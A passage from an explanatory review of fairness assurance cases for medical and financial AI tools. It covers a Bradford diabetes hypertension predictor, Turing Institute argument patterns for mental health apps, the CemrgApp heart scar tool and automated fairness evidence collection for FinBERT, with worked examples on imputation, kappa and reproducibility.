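| Documentation | Can the people affected understand the model? | A ranking of the 20 variables by importance |
| **Deployment** | | |
| System implementation | Does the tool fit the clinic's routine, or does someone have to make up for it? | None |
| User training | Do clinicians know how to use the tool, and what happens if they disagree with it? | None |
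| Use and monitoring | Who checks that the tool stays fair, and is it fair to ask them? | None |
| Updating or withdrawal | Who can change or withdraw the tool, and at what point must they? | None |

The deployment rows are empty because the tool was not yet in use. The gap in the design rows is more serious because Kaas and colleagues say assurance should begin at the design stage, long before anyone collects data.

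Dividing a claim by stage makes it harder to overlook a decision, but the argument still needs a warrant, as the one for Rushby's aircraft did, because twelve decisions that each look reasonable can still produce an unfair tool. For example, a clinic may have good reasons not to measure every patient's BMI, and a programmer may have good reasons to fill in the missing values with a simple method, but together these choices can be bad for patients who come in rarely. A complete case would also need a claim about results, such as a limit on how much missed cases can differ between groups. Kaas and colleagues leave room for one at the testing stage, where the team would show that the tool met its chosen fairness measures. The published results for the diabetes tool include only overall figures, so they can't support such a claim.

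### Replacing missing values with averages

Many patients had no value for some of the 20 variables. Ozturk and colleagues filled each gap with the average for that variable, so a patient without a recorded BMI received the average BMI of everyone who had one. Kaas and colleagues say a fairness case would have to justify this choice, because the many ways to deal with missing data affect fairness differently.

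Suppose, as a simplified example, that a tool uses only BMI and labels everyone at 33 or above as high-risk. There are 800 patients in the majority group and 200 in the minority. In each group, half the patients have a BMI of 36 and half have a BMI of 26. The two groups are equally healthy, but BMI is missing at random for 10% of the majority and 60% of the minority. If missing values are replaced with the average recorded BMI, which is 31, the tool labels every patient with a missing value as low-risk.

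| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 800 | 200 |
| Patients with a BMI of 36 | 400 | 100 |
| Those among them without a recorded BMI | 40 | 60 |
| Share of high-risk patients the tool misses | 10% | 60% |

Overall accuracy is still 90%. With a cut-off of 30 instead of 33, the tool would label everyone with a gap as high-risk. It would miss no high-risk patients but would give false alarms to 10% of the majority's low-risk patients and 60% of the minority's.

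Averaging can also hide a real difference between groups. If the true average BMI were 30 in the majority and 34 in the minority, with the same gaps as before, the average of the recorded values would be 30.4, because most of them come from the majority. Filling the gaps with that average would make the minority's average appear to be 31.8 and shrink the difference between the groups from 4 points to 1.8.

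The real tool has 19 other variables that can partly make up for a missing BMI, but Ryan Conmy and colleagues report that each variable was typically missing more than half its values. They warn that filling gaps with averages may bias the results, and they replaced the averages with bag imputation, which uses machine learning to predict the missing values. Ryan, Ozturk and Habli worked on both that paper and *Fair by design*, which still describes the averages. So part of the team had already published a reason to stop using averages when Kaas and colleagues asked for a justification.

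Experiments elsewhere suggest the worry is realistic. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a study in which researchers removed data from real health records to imitate different levels of access to care. The missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for white patients, including predictions of hypertension and diabetes.

Better guesses only partly solve the problem. The York team's clinical expert pointed out that a gap can itself be a warning, because a patient who is ill with something else may miss appointments. Filling the gap removes that warning from the model's data. Digitale et al. (2025) compared ways of handling missing data in clinical prediction and found that models that accept missing values directly performed reasonably well in datasets with frequent measurements, as did reusing a patient's last reading. Either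 might have suited the diabetes tool, though perhaps less well for patients who rarely have a reading.

### Default models and default measures

Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that the team chose the four models because they were among the most common in diabetes research, and chose accuracy and kappa as measures because they were the defaults in its software, the Caret package for the programming language R. Kaas and colleagues see nothing inherently unfair in popular models or default measures, but they want the assurance case to justify them. Ozturk and colleagues' results show why a justification was needed.

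| Model | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 86.67% | 0.1296 |
| Neural network | 95.00% | −0.0034 |
| Random forest | 95.04% | 0.0000 |
| Support vector machine | 95.00% | −0.0008 |
| All four combined | 95.25% | 0.2183 |

Kappa compares the accuracy with the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each label occurs in the data and in the predictions:

kappa = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

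A kappa of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than chance. The random forest's figures match those of a model that gives every patient the same label when about 95% of patients have that label. Such a model is 95% accurate but medically useless. The neural network and the support vector machine did no better.

The combined model did learn something, and its accuracy and kappa together give a rough estimate of how much. If 50 of every 1,000 patients belong to the rarer class, an accuracy of 95.25% and a kappa of 0.218 mean that the model puts about 12 patients in that class, about 7 of them correctly. It misses the other 43 patients who belong there. Ozturk and colleagues do not say which class is rarer. The tool misses about six in every seven patients it is meant to find if the rarer class is high-risk, and labels nearly everyone high-risk if the rarer class is low-risk.

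Ozturk and colleagues noticed the contrast between accuracy and kappa, and thought the combined model's higher kappa noteworthy. But neither measure distinguishes a missed case from a false alarm. Ryan Conmy and colleagues explain that a false alarm may lead to unnecessary medication, usually with minor side effects but occasionally severe ones, while a missed case may end in a heart attack or stroke. With so few cases found overall, the team would need a better model before it could usefully compare missed cases between groups.

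The labels are also open to doubt. Ozturk and colleagues counted patients as high-risk if their blood pressure averaged more than 140/90 over seven days, which is roughly the level at which doctors diagnose hypertension. The label may identify people who already have the condition, although the tool is meant to predict who will develop it. Ryan Conmy and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, which is that some of the important variables may be effects of hypertension.

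### Fairness towards clinicians

Researchers on algorithmic fairness usually consider only the people a system makes predictions about. When researchers on medical AI discuss clinicians, they mostly ask how their use of a tool affects patients. Kaas and colleagues think a team should also be fair to clinicians. If nobody consults clinicians during the design, they may have to rearrange their work around a tool that doesn't fit it, and if the training is poor, they have to teach themselves.

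Clinicians may also take the blame when the tool is wrong. Ryan et al. (2024), in *What's my role?*, note that clinicians can choose not to act on a prediction, for example because they know the patient prefers a particular treatment. This freedom protects patients, but it makes the clinician responsible for deciding when to trust the tool. Ryan, Ozturk and colleagues, in *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, call the tool's output an "independent second opinion". Kaas and colleagues ask whether that means the opinion of a junior colleague or a senior one, and what happens to a clinician who overrules it and turns out to be wrong. Without clear answers, the clinician may absorb the legal blame for failures of the whole system, becoming what some researchers call a "liability sink".

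Clinicians are the obvious people to monitor the tool, for example, because they see its predictions every day. Kaas and colleagues accept that a hospital could fairly give them this job, but only with a justification, such as extra pay or relief from other duties, and evidence that they can do it reliably. The researchers doubt that clinicians can tell when the tool needs an update, because clinicians may not see its overall performance. They also worry that a clinician busy judging the tool will pay less attention to the patient.

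Simple arithmetic supports the doubt about reliability. Suppose the tool's rate of missed cases in one ethnic group doubles from 10% to 20%, and a clinician sees 20 patients a year from that group who will develop hypertension. The expected number of missed cases rises from two to four a year. But even at the old rate, chance would produce four or more in about 13% of years. The clinician also learns of each missed case only months later. Someone with access to results from every clinic could detect the change much sooner.

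The team's safety analysis relies heavily on clinicians. Ryan Conmy and colleagues list six ways in which faults in the BMI data could lead to wrong predictions, including too few patients from an ethnic group with a higher genetic risk of hypertension. The safeguards for all six include discussion between clinician and patient. Some of the other safeguards are hard to apply. An expert can hardly review such a large database by hand, and confidentiality prevents the team from showing clinicians the raw records of similar patients. If these safeguards fail, clinicians have to catch the remaining errors in an ordinary appointment.

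Including clinicians makes the top claim harder to establish, because their interests can conflict with those of patients. A lower threshold for high risk would find more patients in a group the tool tends to miss, but it would also give clinicians more false alarms. A single claim that the tool is "fair" hides this conflict. Separate supporting claims for patients and clinicians would at least show which group each choice would disadvantage.

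### From society to data, design and back

Kaas and colleagues also describe a broader model with four parts, taken from the Alan Turing Institute workbook *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023). It starts with the world, whose existing patterns of discrimination can enter the data through what people record and how they label it. The data shape the design of the system, and the finished system operates in an "ecosystem" of social, political and legal institutions. There it can reinforce the original inequalities and produce new data that reflect them. Kaas and colleagues give predictive policing as an example of this loop.

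The same could happen with the diabetes tool. Suppose people in one part of the city find it hard to get appointments. Their records have more gaps, so a tool that fills the gaps with averages underrates the risk of those who are most ill. Clinicians who trust the tool invite these patients back less often, and the next version is trained on records with even larger gaps. The York work contains no evidence that this has happened in Bradford, but a test before launch would not be enough to rule it out, because the loop begins only when people use the tool.

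Kaas and colleagues find four parts too coarse for organising an assurance case and a list of purely technical machine-learning steps too fine, so they compromise on twelve stages. The broader model still helps a team find defeaters, because it prompts them to ask why data are missing as well as how to fill the gaps.

### Is a diverse team evidence of a fair system?

For the planning stage, Kaas and colleagues ask for an "appropriately diverse" team and evidence of its diversity, and suggest that documents and meeting records may suffice. Such records can show who attended, but they are much weaker evidence that the tool is fair, because the people present may have had no influence or may have missed the problem. Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that diverse teams are not guaranteed to eliminate injustice. Their warrant is that such teams are more likely to notice harms that others overlook,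 and that patients and clinicians can correct developers' mistaken ideas about their lives.

The warrant is plausible, and the project provides a small example in its favour. The clinical expert pointed out that missing data can be a sign of illness. However, Ryan Conmy and colleagues left the matter to the conversation between clinician and patient, because acting on it might have required a more complex model. A record of what each participant objected to, and what the team changed as a result, would be better evidence than a list of names, though it would support only a claim about how the team worked.

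### What became of the project

The research moved from hypertension to heart attacks with *Balancing Acts* (Ozturk, Lawton and Smith et al., 2024), followed by Ozturk's doctoral thesis, *Assuring AI Safety for Managing Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (2025). The University of York's *Researchers to use AI to improve diabetes care for Bradford patients* (2024) describes work on balancing the data by gender, age and ethnicity, and the hope that AI will help patients avoid the worst outcomes. It does not report any clinic using the tool.

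Ozturk's thesis does contain an assurance case, drawn in GSN, but its top-level goal is safety. Ozturk treats fairness as a related concern and leaves a full discussion to separate research. Ozturk argues that some safety measures also make the model fairer, especially those that stop it from neglecting a rare class. Only 10% of the 69,075 patients had a recorded heart attack, so Ozturk tried methods such as giving errors on those patients more weight in training. With this weighting, the combined model's accuracy rose from 98.9% to 99.5%, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.92 to 0.96. These results are far better than the hypertension model's. But the rare class here is people who have had heart attacks, so the improvement may not extend equally to every ethnic group.

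The thesis also handles missing data differently. Ozturk dropped every variable with more than 10% of its values missing and filled the remaining gaps with values from similar patients, which should distort the data less than using overall averages would. But Ozturk removed patients without regular yearly records, so the test results don't measure how well the model would work for them. People with poor access to care are more likely to be in this group.

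## Mental health apps and heart scans: fairness divided by attribute

Kaas and colleagues divided fairness by the stage at which a team makes its decisions. A team can also divide it by attribute, into the things fairness consists of, such as not discriminating against people and not excluding them. The Alan Turing Institute did this for mental health technology, and Burr and colleagues later used a similar division for software that measures scar tissue in the heart.

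### Argument patterns for mental health technology

Digital mental health technology includes wellness apps, virtual reality, software that advises clinicians, and headbands that record brain activity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a series of events in 2022, after which the Institute's team and its stakeholders developed two argument patterns, one for fairness and one for explainability. Fairness was an obvious choice after the discussions. Participants also asked for transparency, some to hold organisations to account and others to give users enough information for informed consent. The Institute's *Developing Trustworthy Assurance* explains that the team chose explainability as the goal that would cover the widest range of these concerns.

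The fairness pattern filled a gap in existing guidance. DTAC, a British assessment form for health technology, covered clinical safety, data protection, security and compatibility with other systems, but not, at the time, how a technology's benefits and risks were distributed.

The pattern relies on a distinction between negative and positive duties. A negative duty forbids harm, such as discrimination. The Alan Turing Institute considers this a minimal standard, because an app can avoid harming anyone and still help few people or none. A positive duty requires the developer to produce benefits, perhaps giving most weight to the people who are worst off. The UK's Public Sector Equality Duty contains both, since it requires public bodies to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

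A team using the pattern describes the system, its context and its stakeholders, and then argues for four attributes. The failures in the last column are invented.

| Attribute | What the team has to argue | A failure this should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | It looked for biases and dealt with them, openly enough for stakeholders to judge whether it covered the ones that concern them | The team checked its data but not its own assumptions about how depressed people talk |
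| Non-exclusion | The technology doesn't widen the digital divide or leave some patients with a worse service | Patients without a recent phone get a leaflet, and everyone else gets the app |
| Non-discrimination | It treats protected groups fairly, with a reason for the chosen fairness measure, and the team has considered other disadvantages such as poor housing | A risk score misses more cases among people who are out of work |
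| Equitable impact | People benefit, keep control of their own care and go on benefiting over time | A free app starts charging once its users depend on it |

Equitable impact is the hardest of these to measure. Workshop participants pointed out that people largely agree on which outcomes are bad, such as chronic stress or suicide, but differ on what recovery means. An app that counts a return to work as success would poorly serve someone whose main goal is to see more of their family. The team could let users set their own goals and compare how many in each group reach them, but a group that has learned to expect little would set low goals and so appear well served.

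The explainability pattern has two branches. In one, the team shows that it followed good practice throughout the project. In the other, it explains particular results in plain language. Four arguments support these branches:

- Transparency and accountability: the team documents who was responsible and why it used certain data. It also declares its funding and conflicts of interest, an issue that participants with experience of these technologies had raised.
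- Responsible governance: it consults people about the problem and the data, has the technical information that an explanation needs, and can communicate that information, including probabilities, to its audience.
- Informed decisions: users get enough explanation without needless detail, and can challenge a result.
- Sustainable impact: explanations stay useful over time. A chatbot that keeps repeating the same irrelevant explanation will lose its users' trust.

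The team borrowed some elements from an earlier pattern by Ward and Habli at York. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2020) divides the claim that a model is interpretable enough into claims about having the right method, context (time, setting and audience) and format. Its example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of tissue types, and another turns the map into a diagnosis. Ward and Habli argue that although neither network is interpretable by itself, the system's logic is transparent to clinicians because they also identify the tissues before making a diagnosis. A clinician can compare the map with the scan, but can't see how the second network used the map to reach a diagnosis.

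York's pattern is narrower than the Turing Institute's, but stricter in one respect, because Ward and Habli require evidence that an explanation is faithful to how the model works. They cite research showing that even explanations that closely match a model can mislead people. The Turing Institute's pattern has more about consultation, funding and the right to object. A mental health app needs both patterns, because users might understand an explanation and have every chance to challenge it even though it isn't the real reason for the app's advice.

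Neither Turing pattern specifies what evidence a team should provide. The Alan Turing Institute thinks the evidence is too difficult to specify without knowing the technology, its users and its setting, and wants developers and regulators to be free to decide as standards develop. Leaving the evidence open makes the patterns easy to reuse but offers little protection against weak evidence. One team could support "people benefit over time" with a two-year trial and another with a survey of ten users, and their diagrams would look the same. The Institute warns against using the patterns as checklists and expects each team to complete them with its own stakeholders, which it acknowledges can take a lot of time and staff.

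### Measuring scar tissue in the heart

CemrgApp is free software for analysing heart images. Its Scar Quantification Tool measures scarring (fibrosis) in the left atrium, the heart's upper left chamber. Scarring contributes to atrial fibrillation, the most common disorder of heart rhythm. Doctors can treat atrial fibrillation with ablation, which isolates or removes the abnormal tissue, but the disorder may return in half of cases. Measuring the scarring could help doctors choose patients for whom ablation is likely to work.

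The patient receives gadolinium, a contrast agent that makes scar look brighter than healthy tissue on a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan. A neural network outlines the atrium, and the software builds a three-dimensional model and projects the scan's brightness onto it. This produces a coloured map and a scar score, the percentage of the surface brighter than a chosen threshold.

Burr and colleagues worked with the CemrgApp team, which had no experience of assurance cases. They limited the case to this one tool because the whole application was too much for a first attempt. The project had set fairness as the goal in advance. The team discussed what fairness meant and where problems might arise, then chose four attributes to organise the argument. Three match those in the mental health pattern, and "diversity and inclusivity" replaces non-exclusion. The top claim is that the tool's design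 and development ensure "fair and equitable use and impact".

| Attribute | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bias mitigation | 1. The tool reduces unwanted variation between operators, and so limits the effect of their cognitive biases | A reproducibility study |
| Diversity and inclusivity | 2. Its images help patients take part in decisions | None |
| | 3. Its interface is intuitive and follows best practice | An operating protocol written with clinicians |
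| Equitable impact | 4. It is open-source and easy for clinicians to obtain | The public code repository and licence |
| | 5. It needs little computing power | None |
| Non-discrimination | 6. It does not discriminate between patient groups, and gives consistent results for users with different levels of training | Training data that were 42% female, mentioned in the text but missing from the diagram |

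Burr and colleagues call the case clearly incomplete, and valued it mainly for helping the team to think and to learn the method.

### Do reproducible results show less bias?

The first claim has the best evidence in the case. Sim, Razeghi and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility of Atrial Fibrosis Assessment Using CMR Imaging*, analysed scans of 60 people: 20 without atrial fibrillation, 20 awaiting ablation and 20 who had already had it. When two observers graded the scarring by eye as none, mild, moderate or severe, their grades correlated only weakly (r = 0.3). Two trained operators using the software agreed much better, with coefficients between 0.88 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

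Burr and colleagues conclude that the tool actively reduces existing biases. Their warrant is that a standard procedure leaves less room for personal judgement. This is reasonable for biases that differ from one operator to another, but not for an error that every operator makes. In simplified form:

reading = true scar + error for the patient's group + operator's error

When two operators measure the same patient, the first two terms are the same in both readings, so the readings differ only because of the operators' own errors. A reproducibility study therefore can't detect an error that affects a whole group.

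Suppose a man and a woman both have scar on 12% of the atrium, and the software underestimates every woman's scar by three percentage points. All operators will report 12% for the man and 9% for the woman, so they will agree perfectly. Earlier researchers have used a cut-off of 10% to predict whether atrial fibrillation will return, which would give these two patients different predictions.

The choice of threshold shows even more clearly that agreement differs from accuracy. Sim and colleagues tried three thresholds, each based on how bright the atrial wall is compared with the blood inside the atrium. Razeghi, Sim and colleagues (2020), in *Fully Automatic Atrial Fibrosis Assessment Using a Multilabel Convolutional Neural Network*, later applied the same thresholds to scans of 89 patients taken before their first ablation.

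| What counts as scar | Agreement between two operators | Average score, atrial fibrillation returned | Average score, it did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.97 times as bright as blood | 0.88 | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| At least 1.61 times as bright | 0.99 | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| At least 3.3 standard deviations above blood | 0.96 | 7.6% | 4.6% |

The threshold of 1.61 gave the best agreement, but it was the only one at which the two groups of patients did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The lack of a significant difference isn't a fault in itself, because this threshold detects dense scar, which patients who have never had an ablation mostly lack. By contrast, Sim and colleagues found that the lowest threshold marked an average of 37% of the atrium as scar in people without atrial fibrillation, probably because it counts tissue slightly darker than blood as scar. They also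 warn that automation may limit accuracy even as it improves reproducibility.

Operators of the software still have to use their judgement to choose a threshold. *Combining clinical and left atrial electromechanical remodelling data* used CemrgApp to calculate scar with four thresholds, two of which Sim and colleagues had not tested.

The study also tested an older version of the tool. In 2019 operators still outlined the atrium by hand, which took about 15 minutes per scan, whereas a neural network does this in the tool Burr and colleagues describe. Razeghi and colleagues' results would fit the current claim better. But when the software does more by itself, agreement between operators is weaker evidence about bias, since even a program that gave every patient a score of 12% would be perfectly reproducible.

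To support the claim about cognitive bias, the team could give operators the same scans twice, changing the patient's recorded sex the second time, much as Hauer and colleagues' testers swap the gender on job applications. If the readings changed less with the software than with visual assessment, the software would have reduced that bias. To find an error that affects a whole group, the team would instead have to compare the scores with another measure of scar, group by group.

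### Images for patients, an interface for clinicians

Burr and colleagues say they have no evidence that the tool's images help patients take part in decisions. They suggest surveys, focus groups, trials of different images, and counting patients' questions or timing decisions. The last two measures are hard to interpret. For example, a patient may ask many questions because the map is engaging or because it is confusing. It would be better to ask patients afterwards to explain what the map showed and what choices they had.

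As evidence about the interface, the team offers the operating protocol it wrote with clinicians and notes that the default colours follow research community conventions. Burr and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, and want formal tests with a representative sample of users. Until then, the team relies on comments through GitHub, the website that hosts the code, and few users leave any. Some may prefer email to opening an account. Those who comment are probably more used to software than the average clinician, so the team would hear least from the people who find the tool hardest to use. Formal tests should also include colour-blind clinicians, because the tool uses colour to show scar.

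The team labels this attribute diversity and inclusivity "for project governance", but both claims are about the finished product. An intuitive interface does not show that different kinds of people had a say in the project. The protocol is weak evidence that they did, since clinicians helped to write it, but the case contains no claim about patients' part in running the project.

### Does free software have an equitable impact?

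CemrgApp's licence lets anyone use, change and distribute the code, which is on a public website. This fully establishes that the tool is open-source. Burr and colleagues connect open-source status to equitable impact by pointing out that health services differ in the software they can obtain. The warrant is limited but sound, because a hospital that has a scanner but can't afford commercial software does benefit.

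But the software's price is only one obstacle. *Interactions between atrial fibrosis and inflammation in atrial fibrillation*, a medical review, notes that some institutions lack MRI equipment or doctors with expertise in heart MRI. According to Razeghi and colleagues, the automated version also needs two types of scan, and many groups take only one. Even at leading centres, only 17% to 40% of the scar images were good enough for diagnosis.

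Free software can therefore widen a gap between patients. Suppose ablation succeeds for 50% of patients everywhere, and the tool raises this to 60% in hospitals that can use it. If 80% of city patients and 20% of rural patients go to such hospitals, success rises to 58% in the city and 52% in the countryside. Nobody is worse off, but there is now a six-point gap where there was none. Whether this is acceptable is an ethical question, and anyone who claims equitable impact ought to answer it. In the mental health pattern, access belongs mainly under non-exclusion, while equitable impact concerns who benefits in the end. The CemrgApp case has claims about access but none about patients' health.

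The team has no evidence yet for its claim about computing power and is still looking for a suitable measure. This should be the easiest gap to fill. Razeghi and colleagues report that automation cut the processing time from 15 minutes to 3, but they used specialist graphics processors. The team could run the tool on ordinary hospital computers and publish the times.

### Training data that were 42% female

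The sixth claim is the closest to what most people mean by fairness, and the evidence for it is weak. The team balanced its data by sex, and 42% of the patients were women. Burr and colleagues consider this balance particularly important because heart research has had too little data on women. But the claim is about the model's outputs, and a network trained on equal numbers of men and women can still outline women's hearts less accurately than men's.

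Balancing data by sex does not ensure fairness across other attributes. Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, examined a similar tool, a neural network that outlines the heart's lower chambers. According to the review *Applications and implementation of generative artificial intelligence in cardiovascular imaging*, the network's images came from a database balanced by sex but not by race, and it was less accurate for minority ethnic groups. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* explains that a model can adapt to the majority if images differ between groups and most of the training images come from one group. Burr and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to check accuracy for other groups, such as older people and people with other illnesses, and say that suitable data are scarce and costly.

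The published tests are too small to settle the question even for women. Razeghi and colleagues had 207 patients and set aside 20% of them, about 41 people, for testing. If 42% of those were women, there were about 17. A tool that badly misdrew the atrium in one woman in ten would have about a one in six chance of making no such mistake among 17 women. They repeated the random split three times, which helps a little, but their main results do not separate women from men.

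When comparing the sexes, the team should compare the tool's errors among men and women of similar age, rather than test for equal average scores. *Impact of gender on left atrial low-voltage zones* cites a study that found more scar on these scans among women with atrial fibrillation, and notes that women generally develop the condition about ten years later than men. An accurate tool might well give women higher scores on average.

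There is no agreed way to know how much scar a living heart really has, so Razeghi and colleagues compared the software with manual analysis by clinicians, who disagree among themselves. They assessed the network's outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Pairs of operators scored 0.85 for the blood-filled chamber but 0.40 for the veins leading into it. The network scored higher, but if the clinicians all made the same error with women's scans, the network would score well for repeating it.

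Balanced training data also matter only for the part of the tool that learns. The network outlines the atrium, but a fixed brightness threshold from earlier research determines what counts as scar. If the threshold suits men better than women, adding more women to the network's training data won't fix that.

No evidence supports the second half of the claim, about users with different levels of training. The operators in Sim and colleagues' study were trained, and the clinicians who prepared Razeghi and colleagues' data had experience with heart MRI. The case also assumes trained users. The team would do better to drop this half or make it a separate claim.

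Any result would also need regular updates, because the developers keep adjusting the network with new batches of scans from partner clinicians, and each batch may change how well the network works for a particular group. A company can repeat Hauer and colleagues' hiring tests automatically after every change, but the CemrgApp team would first need a diverse set of test scans, which Burr and colleagues say it lacks.

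### A research tool with a diagnostic context

The case gives its context as use by trained healthcare professionals "to support diagnosis and decision-making". Burr and colleagues write elsewhere in the report that CemrgApp is purely a research tool and that nobody uses it for diagnosis in the clinic. The team chose the clinical use to give the exercise a clear focus, and it is sensible to plan for such use. But someone who saw only the diagram would think the tool was already helping doctors treat patients.

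The context also changes what the team has to show. For diagnosis, the team needs evidence that the tool works equally well for the patients whose treatment depends on it. In research, no patient's treatment depends on a score, but an error affecting a whole group could still do harm. If the tool gave women scores that were too low, a study comparing the sexes would report a false difference, and doctors might later base a treatment threshold on it. The case should state its context as planned clinical use and list what has to be true before that use begins.

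The diagram also omits most of the doubts that Burr and colleagues discuss in their text, such as the shortage of diverse test data. They quote the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's admission that assurance cases rarely include arguments against their own top claim. They propose opening cases to public criticism wherever confidentiality allows, because they hold that a team should be able to give reasons that others could accept. Outsiders could criticize a case much better if the diagram showed the known defeaters next to the claims they could undermine.

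### Attributes or project stages?

Attributes specify what a fairness claim means in terms people care about, such as discrimination and exclusion. A team that has to argue about equitable impact must at least consider hospitals without scanners, which a list of project stages might never bring up. None of the twelve questions in the map for the diabetes tool is about whether clinics in poorer areas could afford the tool. A team could answer all twelve well without saying who should benefit.

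An argument by attribute is more likely to miss decisions that don't seem to raise ethical questions when the team makes them. Razeghi and colleagues used only images good enough for diagnosis, and movement and breathing can spoil a scan. If very ill patients find it harder to lie still, the data will contain too few of them. The software also looks for scar from 1 mm inside the atrium's inner surface to 3 mm outside it, although measurements of the wall's thickness range from 1.1 to 6.5 mm. They varied this depth and found that its effect on the scores was just short of significance (P = 0.06, threshold 0.05), but they did not report the effect for each sex. Neither decision appears in the fairness case. A team working through the stages would have had to consider the choice of images under data extraction and the search depth under model design.

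Dividing a case by stage also makes it easier to assign responsibility, because particular people collect the data or train the users, while no department is responsible for non-discrimination. The CemrgApp case has no claims about who will monitor the tool or who can start an update, although the map for the diabetes tool includes questions about both. It also has no claims about what happens when a clinician disagrees with the tool, which Burr and colleagues ask about for the diabetes tool.

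Attributes also overlap. Balancing the training data by sex appears under non-discrimination but would fit just as well under bias mitigation, so a team might count the same evidence twice or assume that another part of the argument covers it. The two ways of dividing fairness are not entirely separate, because the team's labels already refer to parts of the project, such as bias mitigation "across project lifecycle" and non-discrimination "in model outcomes".

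Burr and colleagues leave open whether the two approaches can be fully integrated, or whether one is better for a given project. They had little basis for an answer, because both of their examples were unfinished research projects and each used only one approach. Any difference between the cases might therefore come from the tools themselves. Burr and colleagues also regard variety in methods as a strength. Two teams could test the approaches by writing separate cases for the same tool, one by attribute and one by stage, and comparing the defeaters they found.

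Combining all four attributes with all twelve stages would be laborious, because many of the 48 combinations would be empty or trivial. Some would be useful, though. For example, a team considering equitable impact at the withdrawal stage would ask what happens to poorer hospitals that rely on CemrgApp if its developers stop maintaining it. A team could probably get most of the benefit by using attributes for the main claims and then checking each stage for defeaters to each claim.

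### Reusing patterns, from mental health to digital twins

The CemrgApp team took its attributes from earlier research and from projects in which stakeholders had helped to develop them. Without these attributes, a team new to the method might never have considered the cost of software as a matter of fairness. But the reasons that justify a pattern in one setting do not automatically apply in another. People who discussed mental health apps had reasons to emphasise personal control and lasting benefit, and heart patients might choose differently. Burr and colleagues describe discussions with members of the project team, but no consultation with heart patients about the four attributes. The case should also give a reason for replacing non-exclusion with diversity and inclusivity, but it gives none.

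Work on patterns has continued with digital twins, which are computer models of particular physical things, such as a bridge or a patient's heart, that take in data from the real one. The Alan Turing Institute and University of York report three draft patterns, developed with about 45 researchers and developers: one for explainable twins in health, one for safe and fair twins in infrastructure, and one for accurate twins in the natural environment. Combining safety and fairness in the infrastructure pattern is useful because the two goals can conflict. A twin that directs repairs to the busiest bridges may prevent the most accidents but leave remote villages with the worst bridges. The participants all study or build digital twins, so the patterns still need the views of the people the twins will affect.

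Reuse also depends on the software. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* says that users can browse and adapt cases and patterns that others have made public, and that community plug-ins that could add pattern templates are still to come. Burr and colleagues also wanted reusable modules, so that a team could insert a finished argument, such as one about data quality, into a larger case. The team would need to check the argument's context each time, since an argument that data are good enough for research may not hold for diagnosis. Since October 2024, a research programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation has supported the platform. The programme's leader, Steven Niederer, co-wrote both heart-scan studies and the report containing the CemrgApp case.

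## Financial news analysis: collecting fairness evidence automatically

Whenever the CemrgApp developers retrain their neural network on new scans, someone has to notice that the old results may no longer hold, run new tests, and edit the assurance case. In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) propose automating much of this work. A team would first agree on its claims with stakeholders. Software would then continuously collect evidence for those claims from the tests and documents the team already produces.

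Sabuncuoglu and colleagues demonstrate the method on financial sentiment analysis, in which a language model labels news items as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use the labels as one signal among many. If the model labels news about richer countries too favourably, companies elsewhere may attract less investment than they deserve, and people there may eventually be worse off. The researchers worked through the example themselves, using FinBERT, a freely available language model for financial text.

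### Eight claims about data, model and interaction

The top claim is that the system treats the Global South and the Global North fairly when it analyses financial news. The two groups follow UN Trade and Development's classification and correspond roughly to developing and developed countries. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues note that a team could divide places differently, for instance by how well the news covers them.

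The team divides the claim using two strategies. Under group fairness, it compares the model's overall results for the two regions. Under individual fairness, it checks that similar news items get similar labels. A model could pass one check and fail the other. For example, it might label "profits rose in Kenya" and "profits rose in Canada" identically, but often misread Indian reports that count in lakhs (units of 100,000). Comparing error rates could reveal that problem, which swapping country names would never do.

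Eight supporting claims below the strategies cover the data, the model and how people interact with it. The table paraphrases the claims and lists the evidence from the worked example.

| Part | Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The news sources come from both regions | A count of Indian news items that mention organisations or countries |
| | The training data contain varied viewpoints | None |
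| Model | Analysts and regulators can understand and check the results | Word-level explanations of selected items |
| | The results are fair and accurate across regions | Accuracy on Indian news, and three fairness measures |
| | Confidence scores let users judge how reliable a label is | A wrong label with 100% confidence |
| Interaction | Reports give users insight into the analysis | The project's logs and documentation |
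| | The system complies with financial regulations | None |
| | Analysts, regulators and others can give feedback | None |

The evidence about confidence scores counts against the claim, because a user who relied on them would have trusted a mistake. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues say the claims do not cover every stage of development.

### Documentation cards and the fairness log

Sabuncuoglu and colleagues want "justified evidence", meaning evidence based on measurable and reproducible results. One alternative is formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has some property. *Justified Trust in AI Fairness Assessment using Existing Metadata Entities*, a related paper that applies their approach to credit risk, explains that formal verification is rare in large systems because it is costly and complex.

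Developers already record much of the evidence in standard documents called cards. A data card describes where a dataset came from, whom it represents and its known biases. A model card gives a model's intended use, training data and test results, ideally with results for each group. A use case card describes who will use the system and for what, which provides context for the assurance case. Teams often also keep a risk register. *System Transparency Artefacts*, part of the project's online guide, recommends giving each risk in the register an owner and a link to the relevant software issue.

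According to the short model card *finbert-tone*, FinBERT's training text contained 4.9 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which 2.5 billion came from 10-K and 10-Q reports, which companies file with the US securities regulator. More than half of the text came from one kind of document in one Northern country, which is a serious objection to the claim about varied viewpoints. The team could have raised this objection before running any tests.

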